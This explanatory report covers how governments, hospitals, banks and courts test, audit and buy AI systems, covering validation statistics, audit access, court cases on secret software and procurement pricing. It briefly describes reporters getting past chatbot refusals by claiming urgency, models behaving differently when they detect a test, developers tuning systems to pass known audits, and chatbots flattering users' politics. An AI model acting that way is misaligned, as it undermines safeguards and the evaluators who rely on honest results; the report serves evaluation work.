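Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger difference when they evaluated each prediction instead of each hospital stay. In most studies, researchers take the highest score from each stay and check whether the patient developed sepsis. By that method, the Tufts hospitals would get six false alarms for every true one. Clinicians, however, receive alerts one at a time. When the team checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts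 to spare their staff, but in this analysis muting them for eight hours cut the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could mute a later correct one. Results for single predictions depend on how far ahead the researchers look, but they come closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

None of these tests measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after an alarm based on Epic's model came into use. They treat the result cautiously because the study identified cases from billing codes. Staff who are looking for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. A silent test can rule out a bad product, but a hospital can't learn whether staff will act on the alarms until they use them.

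### How many cases are enough

Few buyers can test a product on 200,000 cases, and many try it on a hundred or fewer. If a system gets 90 out of 100 right, its true rate on all such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The range comes from asking which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising. For a true rate *r* and *n* test cases, chance alone will keep the observed rate within this distance of *r* about 95% of the time:

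1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

If the true rate is 83%, the distance is 7.4 percentage points, so it covers the 7-point gap to a result of 90%. If the true rate is 82%, the distance is 7.5 points, which is slightly less than the 8-point gap. At the upper end, the same calculation allows a true rate of 94% but excludes 95%.

To halve the width of the range, the buyer needs roughly four times as many cases. A buyer that needs at least 85% of answers to be right cannot be confident of that after 90 correct answers out of 100. After 180 out of 200, the range is about 85% to 93%, so the buyer can be confident, but only barely.

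Results for a subgroup are much less certain. If 20 of the 100 test cases come from Spanish speakers and the system gets 18 of them right, its true accuracy for Spanish speakers could be from about 70% to 97%, or 68% to 99% by a more cautious method. The system might serve them better than everyone else, or much worse.

Large tests have the same problem when the outcome is rare. Tuttle and colleagues studied almost 32,000 hospital stays and concluded that the alarm performed similarly across racial groups. But only 77 of the sepsis cases were among Black patients. The alarm caught 60% of those, so its true sensitivity for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 70%, compared with a range of 60% to 66% for white patients. The alarm may therefore still be substantially worse for Black patients. The difference by age was large enough to detect even with a small group. The alarm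 caught 19 of 54 cases (35%) in patients under 34 and 67% of cases in those over 69.

Sampling error also affects the comparison with staff. Suppose that a system and a caseworker each decide the same 200 cases and give equally good answers on 180 of them. Of the other 20, only the system is right in 14 and only the caseworker is right in six. The system looks better, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

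A system can reach the buyer's pass mark by luck. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100 cases, a system that is right 85% of the time has about a one in ten chance of passing. If a buyer tests five such systems, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The buyer should therefore test the winner again on fresh cases before signing, and should count every attempt if the seller asks to adjust its product and try again.

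### What changes with a general-purpose model

A buyer can check a sepsis alarm's scores against which patients develop sepsis. But a general-purpose model might write a two-page summary of an appeal file, and the buyer first has to decide what counts as a mistake. A welfare office could have caseworkers list the facts that a summary of each test file must contain. Graders would then count the facts the model left out and the statements the file does not support, giving more weight to a wrong deadline than to a clumsy sentence. If they also grade summaries by staff, without knowing who or what wrote each one, the office gets its baseline from the same test. A second model can grade the summaries more cheaply, but the office then has to check that model's grades against those given by people.

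Makers of large models publish many scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Buyers could use these scores instead of running their own tests, but the scores' usefulness depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined construct validity in a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. It warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the benchmark has low construct validity, and it provides a checklist for designing better benchmarks. More recent work, such as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tries to measure construct validity numerically.

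Even a valid benchmark may not measure what a buyer needs to know. A set of multiple-choice law questions could be an excellent test of legal knowledge without showing a court whether a model can find the relevant precedents in a long file and report them accurately, without inventing cases. Such scores are more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

The wording of a request can also change the answer, so a test should use requests written by real staff, including hurried ones, and should send some of them several times. Models can sometimes detect signs that a prompt comes from a test and respond differently. A silent run on live work reduces that risk because the cases are real. A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a review of AI systems that carry out several steps of laboratory work,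 advises staff to consider validating a system again when its model, prompts or sources change.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 ran into several of these problems. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake was serious enough that it could have led someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

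The error rate on voting questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so an election office choosing a chatbot would have learned little from the chatbots' average error rate. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. Some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. Innovating for the Public Good reported finding comparable answers through the developer interface and the website.

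The right version to test depends on what the customer is buying. If a county builds its own helpline through the developer interface, the test conditions may be close to what its residents will get. If the county tells staff to use the website, it should test the website. Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve how it handles requests for voting advice, so the same model could behave differently there than through the developer interface.

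The product was also due to change during the month of the test. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers about elections. An office that relied on the October figures in December could reject a product that has improved or trust one that has become worse.

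NPR's smaller test shows how much the wording of a request can matter. Its reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, so a tester who sent each only one request would have recorded a perfect result. The reporters then got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had produced a list of candidates for at least some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to provoke a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair objection to treating the result as an error rate, but it is less persuasive if the buyer wants to know whether a safeguard works, since some members of the public will keep trying after a refusal.

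### A shared place to try models

Many buyers never test the system. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not try products behind a seller's paywall before signing a contract. The US General Services Administration (GSA) has removed that obstacle for some federal agencies. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies before choosing one, with no up-front cost, as GSA's *AI in action* (2025) describes. The tools include chat, code generation and document summaries.

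Having access to a model is not the same as testing it. In March 2026 the GSA announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, to develop clearer and more consistent tests for the USAi platform. The centre will choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. MeriTalk later reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026.

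A shared platform can spare each agency the cost of building its own and let specialists design tests that a small agency could not, but the agency must still supply its own cases and decide which errors are serious. A trial of a model on USAi also does not show how a seller's finished product will behave if the seller has added its own instructions, data and software. USAi serves federal agencies only, so it does not cover state courts, school districts and county welfare offices, which make many of the decisions discussed here.

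### Why banks are expected to test what they buy

Banks are a partial exception to the pattern of buyers taking a seller's word. They buy models to score borrowers, detect fraud and estimate losses, and US regulators have published guidance on managing such models since 2011. The current version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators, calls validating sellers' products an important part of that work. Under the guidance, the same principles apply even though a seller may withhold code, data and methods. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and compare the model's outputs with what later happens.

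Validation should generally come before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The city reviewers who got no answer from a seller before the purchase went ahead lacked that standing.

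The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, leaving banks to cover them through their general risk management. It therefore covers a credit score that a bank buys, but not a generative AI chatbot that advises customers.

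Regulators have begun to fill that gap. They have started asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the April guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). It has since produced a framework for its examiners on more advanced systems, with sections on testing and on risks from sellers. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions to ask and documents to request, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

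The guidance shows that regulators consider it reasonable to ask a buyer to validate a model whose code it can't see, though it doesn't show how well banks do this. Banks have two advantages that explain much of the difference. A bank loses money when a credit model underestimates risk, whereas a wrongly refused benefit harms the claimant more than the welfare office. Examiners also visit banks and can ask to see the tests. But the regulators generally leave smaller banks out of the guidance, and most courts and school districts have fewer technical staff than a large bank. The guidance allows outside parties to do the validation, which may be more realistic for institutions of that size.

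## Calling in courts, auditors and official evaluators

Hospitals rely on regulators to evaluate the medicines they buy instead of running their own trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reads the manufacturer's trial results, inspects its factories and can refuse to let it sell the drug. Defenders of off-the-shelf AI can argue that courts and schools likewise may not need to understand a product if they can rely on somebody who does. This is a strong reply to the critics because it holds even if buyers lack expertise.

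The reply works only if the AI evaluator has access, competence, independence and power comparable to a drug regulator's. The FDA sees confidential data, employs people who can interpret it and can keep a product off the market. Drug makers pay it fees, but they can't choose a more lenient regulator instead.

Even with a good evaluator, buyers would still have to do some testing themselves. The right threshold for Epic's sepsis alarm varied widely between hospitals, whereas a pill contains the same dose in every hospital. Hospitals could learn from an official approval that the alarm is worth considering, but each would still have to run it on its own patients to find the right threshold.

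### Three court cases about secret software

Unlike most auditors, courts can order a company to hand over information. In three American cases, people challenged decisions based on software that the seller treated as a trade secret, meaning confidential information that gives a company an advantage over its competitors.

Eric Loomis, the defendant who objected to Wisconsin's use of gender in COMPAS scores, also objected to the secrecy about how the scores were calculated. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe refused to disclose how it weighted the facts about him.

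In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis, holding that a judge can consider a COMPAS score without violating due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, as long as the judge observes certain limits. The judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

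On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. A defendant can catch a miscounted arrest this way but can't find out whether the software gives arrests too much weight, and the judges didn't know either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS" was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about its product, but the court refused. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

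Teachers in Houston got further. Their school district rated them partly on how much their pupils' test scores had grown compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and kept its code secret from the teachers and the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, yet it admitted that it neither checked the ratings nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's rating.

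In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' procedural due-process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to ensure that SAS had calculated their scores correctly. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests they could not challenge, because the urine samples no longer existed. He rejected all the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for policy, and wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

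Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that when a public body bases high-stakes employment decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A seller may therefore lose a customer even though it can keep its secrets.

The Houston district settled, so no court finally decided whether it had violated the teachers' rights. It paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores (Loewus 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the promise lasts as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The due-process claim concerned only whether SAS had calculated the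 scores correctly, and even correct scores could be a poor measure of teaching.

An appeal court in New Jersey granted the defence in a murder case access to a seller's code. The prosecutors' DNA samples did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis, so they sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked the defendant, Corey Pickett, to a revolver and a ski mask. TrueAllele applies a statistical model that people wrote in code, unlike systems that learn their rules from examples. Pickett's lawyers wanted to know whether the code did what the company said, which no outsider had ever checked.

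In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey held that when the prosecution uses an expert who relies on novel DNA-analysis software, the defendant is entitled to the source code and related records, such as bug reports and change logs. The defendant must first show a particular need for the material, and the court must protect the seller with an order limiting who may see it and how they may use it. Under the ruling, judges should weigh whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can safeguard the company's property, and any other factors particular to the case.

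The court found that Pickett had met that test. It gave him access only so that he could challenge the software at a hearing on whether the science was reliable enough for trial. It did not find TrueAllele unreliable or exclude the evidence. Later that month, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

The New Jersey judges were influenced by what happened when other courts opened similar programs to review. New York City's medical examiner had used its own DNA software in thousands of prosecutions before a 2017 code review showed that it did not work as intended. The judges also wrote that analysts had found coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor, that led to misleading results. STRmix (2021) replied that outside groups' briefs had given the court some incorrect information about its product.

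Courts are slow and patchy evaluators. All three rulings came years after a public body had started using the software, and only because someone with a lawyer stood to lose their liberty or their job. Applicants rejected by a private employer have no such due-process claim. Source code reveals less about a system that learned from data than about one whose rules were written by hand.

### Whether sellers to government should give up secrecy

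The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) calls on companies that sell AI to governments to waive trade secrecy and any other legal claim that prevents full auditing of their software. It recommends that public buyers demand this waiver before signing a contract, so that no one has to sue later.

Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued to the New Jersey court that the company's code should stay secret. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors could profit from the code. He also thought that reading it would achieve little, because TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, and a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. The company had published its method, let people test the program over the internet and could point to more than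 thirty validation studies and publications.

These are reasonable arguments, but the validation studies were weaker evidence than Perlin suggested. The judges noted that he had failed to mention that he and current and former employees took part in them. Upturn, an advocacy group, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the company cited, which matters because a new version can contain new errors.

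Perlin's worry about competitors is little reason to keep the code from an auditor who has promised not to share it. Intellectual property law, the court wrote, "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from the parties at such a hearing. A waiver that let auditors inspect a system in confidence could meet most of AI Now's demand at little commercial cost. The public would then have to trust the auditors, so who they were and who paid them would matter a great deal.

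### What each kind of access can establish

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the seller lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box and white-box access with "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents and other information about how the developer built and tested the system.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
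|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input | Error rates on the test cases, differences between groups, examples of failure | Causes, and failures that the test cases don't trigger |
| White-box | Parameters and internal computations, and the ability to retrain the model | Rare failures, hidden abilities, what the model registers about a person | How the developer chose its data and what its own tests found |
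| Documents | Training data, code, methods, internal test results | Where a fault came from, and what the developer knew and did about it | How the system behaves on new cases |

Black-box tests can find faults but can't prove that a system has none. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 typical cases through a system and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*) to the power of 3,000, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, but an agency that decides 200,000 cases a year could still make up to 200 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, so it doesn't cover kinds of applicants the auditor never thought to include.

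Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the system to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box explanations are also unreliable. Changing one fact at a time and watching the output often fails to identify what caused a decision. If auditors ask a language model to explain its decision, the explanation may not match how the model reached it.

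White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a mistake, and make those changes, instead of guessing which inputs might cause trouble. The auditor can also check what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell liberal and conservative users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access could only collect conversations and look for differences, while one with white-box access could also try to work out a user's politics from the model's internal computations. If that proved impossible even for users who had revealed their politics, it would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers in this way. An employer might want a similar check on whether a CV screener infers applicants' ethnicity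 from their names. These methods are imperfect, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works.

Documents can explain results that querying the system cannot. For instance, an auditor who saw only the scores from Epic's sepsis alarm could not have discovered that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases in its own tests. Documents also show whether a developer found a problem in its own tests and sold the product anyway.

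Companies have argued that outsiders need less than this. In 2021, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. A milder version has some support. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system, works for every type of model and carries less risk of leaks. They leave open when an auditor needs more.

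In many of the purchases discussed here, buyers could probably answer most of their questions with black-box access and good documents. A hospital mainly wants to know how often an alarm is right and how the seller measured that. White-box access is more valuable where a rare failure could be disastrous, or where someone may try to make the system misbehave.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, which the developer grants voluntarily. Access to model internals, training data and internal test results remains very limited. A seller that builds on one of these models can give an auditor access to its own software but not to the underlying model.

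### How to inspect a system without leaking it

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to protect a developer's secrets during an audit. Auditors can work remotely, through an interface that lets them run almost any analysis on the model but keeps its parameters on the developer's computers. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. The third protection is legal and includes confidentiality agreements and penalties like those that apply to financial auditors.

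None of these is foolproof. Some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct a model's parameters, so a developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and a neutral party has to settle the dispute. Researchers have not yet worked out how to design a remote interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit.

The restrictions in a secure room can also make an audit useless. Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, inspect its code under supervision and on video, at a time and place the company chose. He could not have a phone and could take notes only by hand, and a breach would bring an automatic fine of $1 million. Adams objected that he could not run the code or email colleagues in other fields, and he doubted that any expert would accept all the liability.

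Pickett's lawyers proposed terms that protected the company in other ways. Adams would use a separate computer supplied by Cybergenetics, could run the software he needed and could copy relevant lines of code into his report, which the court would keep sealed. Nobody with a stake in a competing product could see the code, and anyone who leaked it would face civil and criminal penalties. The two proposals would protect the code from competitors about equally well, but an expert could do a proper review only under the terms Pickett's lawyers proposed.

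### Who pays the assessor

An assessor with full access may still hesitate to criticise the company that pays them. A recent example is FedRAMP, the programme that is supposed to check the security of cloud services before US federal agencies use them. It relies partly on reports from outside assessors, whom the cloud companies choose and pay.

In March 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined how FedRAMP had handled GCC High, a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. A former reviewer said that in 2020 two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately told FedRAMP that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. This confidential channel revealed problems to FedRAMP,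 but a buyer who read only the official report would miss them.

Kratos says it stands by its assessment and would never sign off on a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it cooperated with its auditors and provided comprehensive documentation. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, denies that the arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. Much of ProPublica's account comes from former officials who spoke anonymously, though it also draws on internal memos and meeting minutes.

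Microsoft did not pay FedRAMP's own reviewers, but they still failed to stop the product from being approved. They had asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypts data as it travels between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in 2023. A second team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product in December 2024 with a warning about unknown risks. It did so largely because agencies had been allowed to use the product during the review and a refusal would have disrupted them.

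FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade. The General Services Administration says FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. That leaves the judgement to buyers, many of whom lack the staff to make it.

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws lessons for the government's AI purchases from the GCC High case, although that case concerns security rather than whether an AI system makes good decisions. A company that sells an AI product has the same reason to prefer a lenient assessor. Financial auditing has the same weakness, since companies pay their own auditors, but US law requires common standards, rules on conflicts of interest and oversight by a public board. AI auditing has few such rules. Governments could also assign the assessor themselves and charge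 the seller a fee, so that the seller doesn't choose who assesses its product.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried to create a market for AI audits by law. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law does not require the audit to test whether the tool picks good employees, and it sets no pass mark.

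The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and other researchers had 155 students check 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools. The law also covers only tools that play a substantial part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or exempt from it.

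The city department in charge had the same difficulty. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025. His office said the department struggled to identify violations, particularly when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit (statement republished by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years. A rejected applicant who doesn't know the employer used AI has no reason to complain. Only three of the 12 test calls that state auditors made to the city's helpline reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

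The department, which can impose penalties, also missed problems in the audits that employers did publish. It reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one compliance issue. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential issues.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and more reviews on its own initiative. In *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper warned clients in January that enforcement might become stricter. The city council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

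New York City's supervision of its own AI has a similar gap. A separate state audit in September 2026 criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use and for leaving some risk assessments voluntary, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports. The city says it is reviewing the recommendations.

### What official evaluators test

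Several governments now have institutes that test AI models, the closest thing to a general AI regulator's laboratory. These institutes have mostly looked for dangers to the public. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it gave priority to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Later that year, the US government gave its own institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a similar focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Independent testers have related interests. Apollo Research, for example, looks for signs that models deceive the people who build or use them.

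The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, may strengthen this kind of testing. Its full name refers to "Frontier Risk Oversight" and "Independent Evaluation", so it seems to be aimed at the most advanced models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the bill, along with an October Reuters report on a dispute over how much of such independent reviews should become public. The dispute matters to buyers because they can't use results that are withheld from them.

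A welfare office can learn little from security tests about whether a product will do the job well, because a model that refuses to help build a weapon may still leave a deadline out of a benefit claimant's file. The American centre's work on tests for USAi, the federal platform for trying out models, is closer to what buyers need, but it does not cover the finished products that a county court or a school would buy.

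Whittaker and colleagues argued in 2018 that a national AI safety body would struggle to acquire enough expertise in every field, and that governments should instead give more power to the agencies that already oversee health, education, criminal justice and welfare. Medicine is furthest along, since regulators already review some AI software as medical devices. But an agency may know its field well and still have nobody who can audit a model, as New York's experience suggests. A general institute could supply testing methods and technical staff, while the specialist agency decides which errors matter.

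Breathalysers may be a better precedent than medicines. Police forces buy them ready-made, and their results can help convict people. Judge Smith observed in the Houston case that most states have procedures to make sure such high-stakes tests are accurate, and that nothing comparable yet existed for teachers' scores. Even so, when New Jersey's Supreme Court made the maker of one breathalyser open its source code to independent reviewers, the reviewers found significant errors.

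## Agreeing the price, the terms and the way out

A test or audit describes a product as it was at the time, and AI companies often replace their models. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November. Customers had 61 days to find out whether the recommended replacement did their work equally well. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that OpenAI planned to shut down its tools for testing models on the same day, so some customers may have had to rebuild their tests too.

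The contract determines whether the buyer can run such tests and what the buyer can do about a bad result. The buyer will get better terms if it can credibly threaten not to sign or renew, but a very cheap first year can weaken that threat.

### AI models for a dollar or less

In 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA) began negotiating directly with technology companies for the whole federal government, under a strategy called OneGov. That August it announced that any agency could use Claude for up to a year for $1 in total, with technical help from Anthropic to get started. OpenAI made a similar offer for ChatGPT, and Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

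Agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In September the GSA said the agreements had given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. Many of those employees may rarely use the tools. OpenAI counts just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

The GSA also says OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from the AI agreements. That is about $400 for each employee with access. The GSA does not explain the calculation in its announcement, but such savings are usually the difference between the list price and the price paid. If so, the figure overstates the benefit, because many agencies would not have bought chatbots for all their staff at the list price.

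The cheap offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had said in December 2025 that he did not expect the next price to be $1. OpenAI's new agreement, which took effect in October, gives agencies 50% off usage charges for 27 months, with no platform fee and no minimum spend. State, local and tribal governments can use it too. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then agreed to a 40% discount on usage, also with no minimum. Google kept its $0.47 price until 15 November.

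Usage charges depend on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agency that gets a 50% discount on tokens but uses twice as many will pay the same total. Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that such bills are hard to predict because sellers do not make clear how they count and charge for tokens. A few heavy users can also account for much of the cost. An agency can protect itself with a spending cap and a monthly breakdown of use if its contract entitles it to both.

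### How a cheap first year can weaken the buyer

Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the government would lose its bargaining power through the dollar deals. Federal purchasing rules have long included warnings against "buying-in", in which a company bids below cost and expects to recover the loss through later changes or follow-on contracts. The larger costs come later, when staff have built their routines around the product, though a token price makes the purchase look almost risk-free.

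Lock-in used to come mainly from technology, such as files that only one company's software could open. Tillipman thinks the dollar deals may create little of that kind, because a chatbot's user can type the same request into a rival product. She describes a behavioural dependence instead, in which employees save projects, refine their prompts and learn what a particular model does well, and most would rather stay than start again. If an agency cuts off a popular tool, employees may also keep using it without approval. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

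A hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees shows how this affects the price. It uses a chatbot free for a year. A rival product of the same quality costs $200 per employee per year, and moving to it would cost another $150 per employee, once, for retraining and rebuilt routines. When the free year ends, the present seller can charge anything up to $350 for the next year before it becomes cheaper to leave. In general, if a rival charges *r* per year and moving costs *s*, the most the seller can charge per year on a contract of *n* years is:

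*r* + *s* / *n*

On a two-year contract the limit would be $275 a year. Suppose that the agency renews one year at a time and pays the full $350 each time:

| | Free offer, later price left open | No free offer, $200 every year | Free offer, later price fixed at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $0 | $2.0 million | $0 |
| Year 2 | $3.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Year 3 | $3.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
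| Total | $7.0 million | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |

The agency is still $500,000 ahead after the second year, and the free offer only becomes a bad deal in the third. The agency would have done best to take the free year and agree the later price before anyone started using the product. Tillipman recommends this, along with limits on pilots, records of how dependent an agency has become, and public disclosure of renewal terms. In August 2026, weeks before the offers were due to expire, most of the renewal terms were still not public.

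The example probably overstates the seller's power. A rival that wants the contract may pay some of the cost of moving, and a seller that raises its price sharply will alarm its other customers. The limit also depends on *s*, which an agency can reduce by keeping its prompts and records outside the product and letting some teams use a competitor's.

The government has a reasonable defence. Laura Stanton, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, says agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a long acquisition. She also argues that agencies lose bargaining power when each negotiates separately, and that OneGov uses the buying power of the whole government. Because OneGov covered several competing products, an agency could compare them at almost no cost.

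Both arguments may be right, since pooled buying strengthens the government's bargaining position and dependence weakens it. The 50% and 40% discounts suggest that the government still had some power when the offers ended, and because there are no minimum orders, an agency can in theory leave easily. But the discounts apply to list prices that the companies set themselves, and agencies have only just started receiving bills based on use.

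The Department of Health and Human Services' experience with Claude shows how hard it can be to stop using a product, even briefly. The department gave Claude to all its employees in December 2025. Alder (2026) reports in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that, with the $1 offer about to end, the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without competing bids. The contract was meant to keep Claude running for its staff, according to Bruce (2026) in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*. The department still intends to hold a wider competition, but Anthropic will enter it after the department's staff have used Claude for most of a year.

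### Terms that keep evaluation possible

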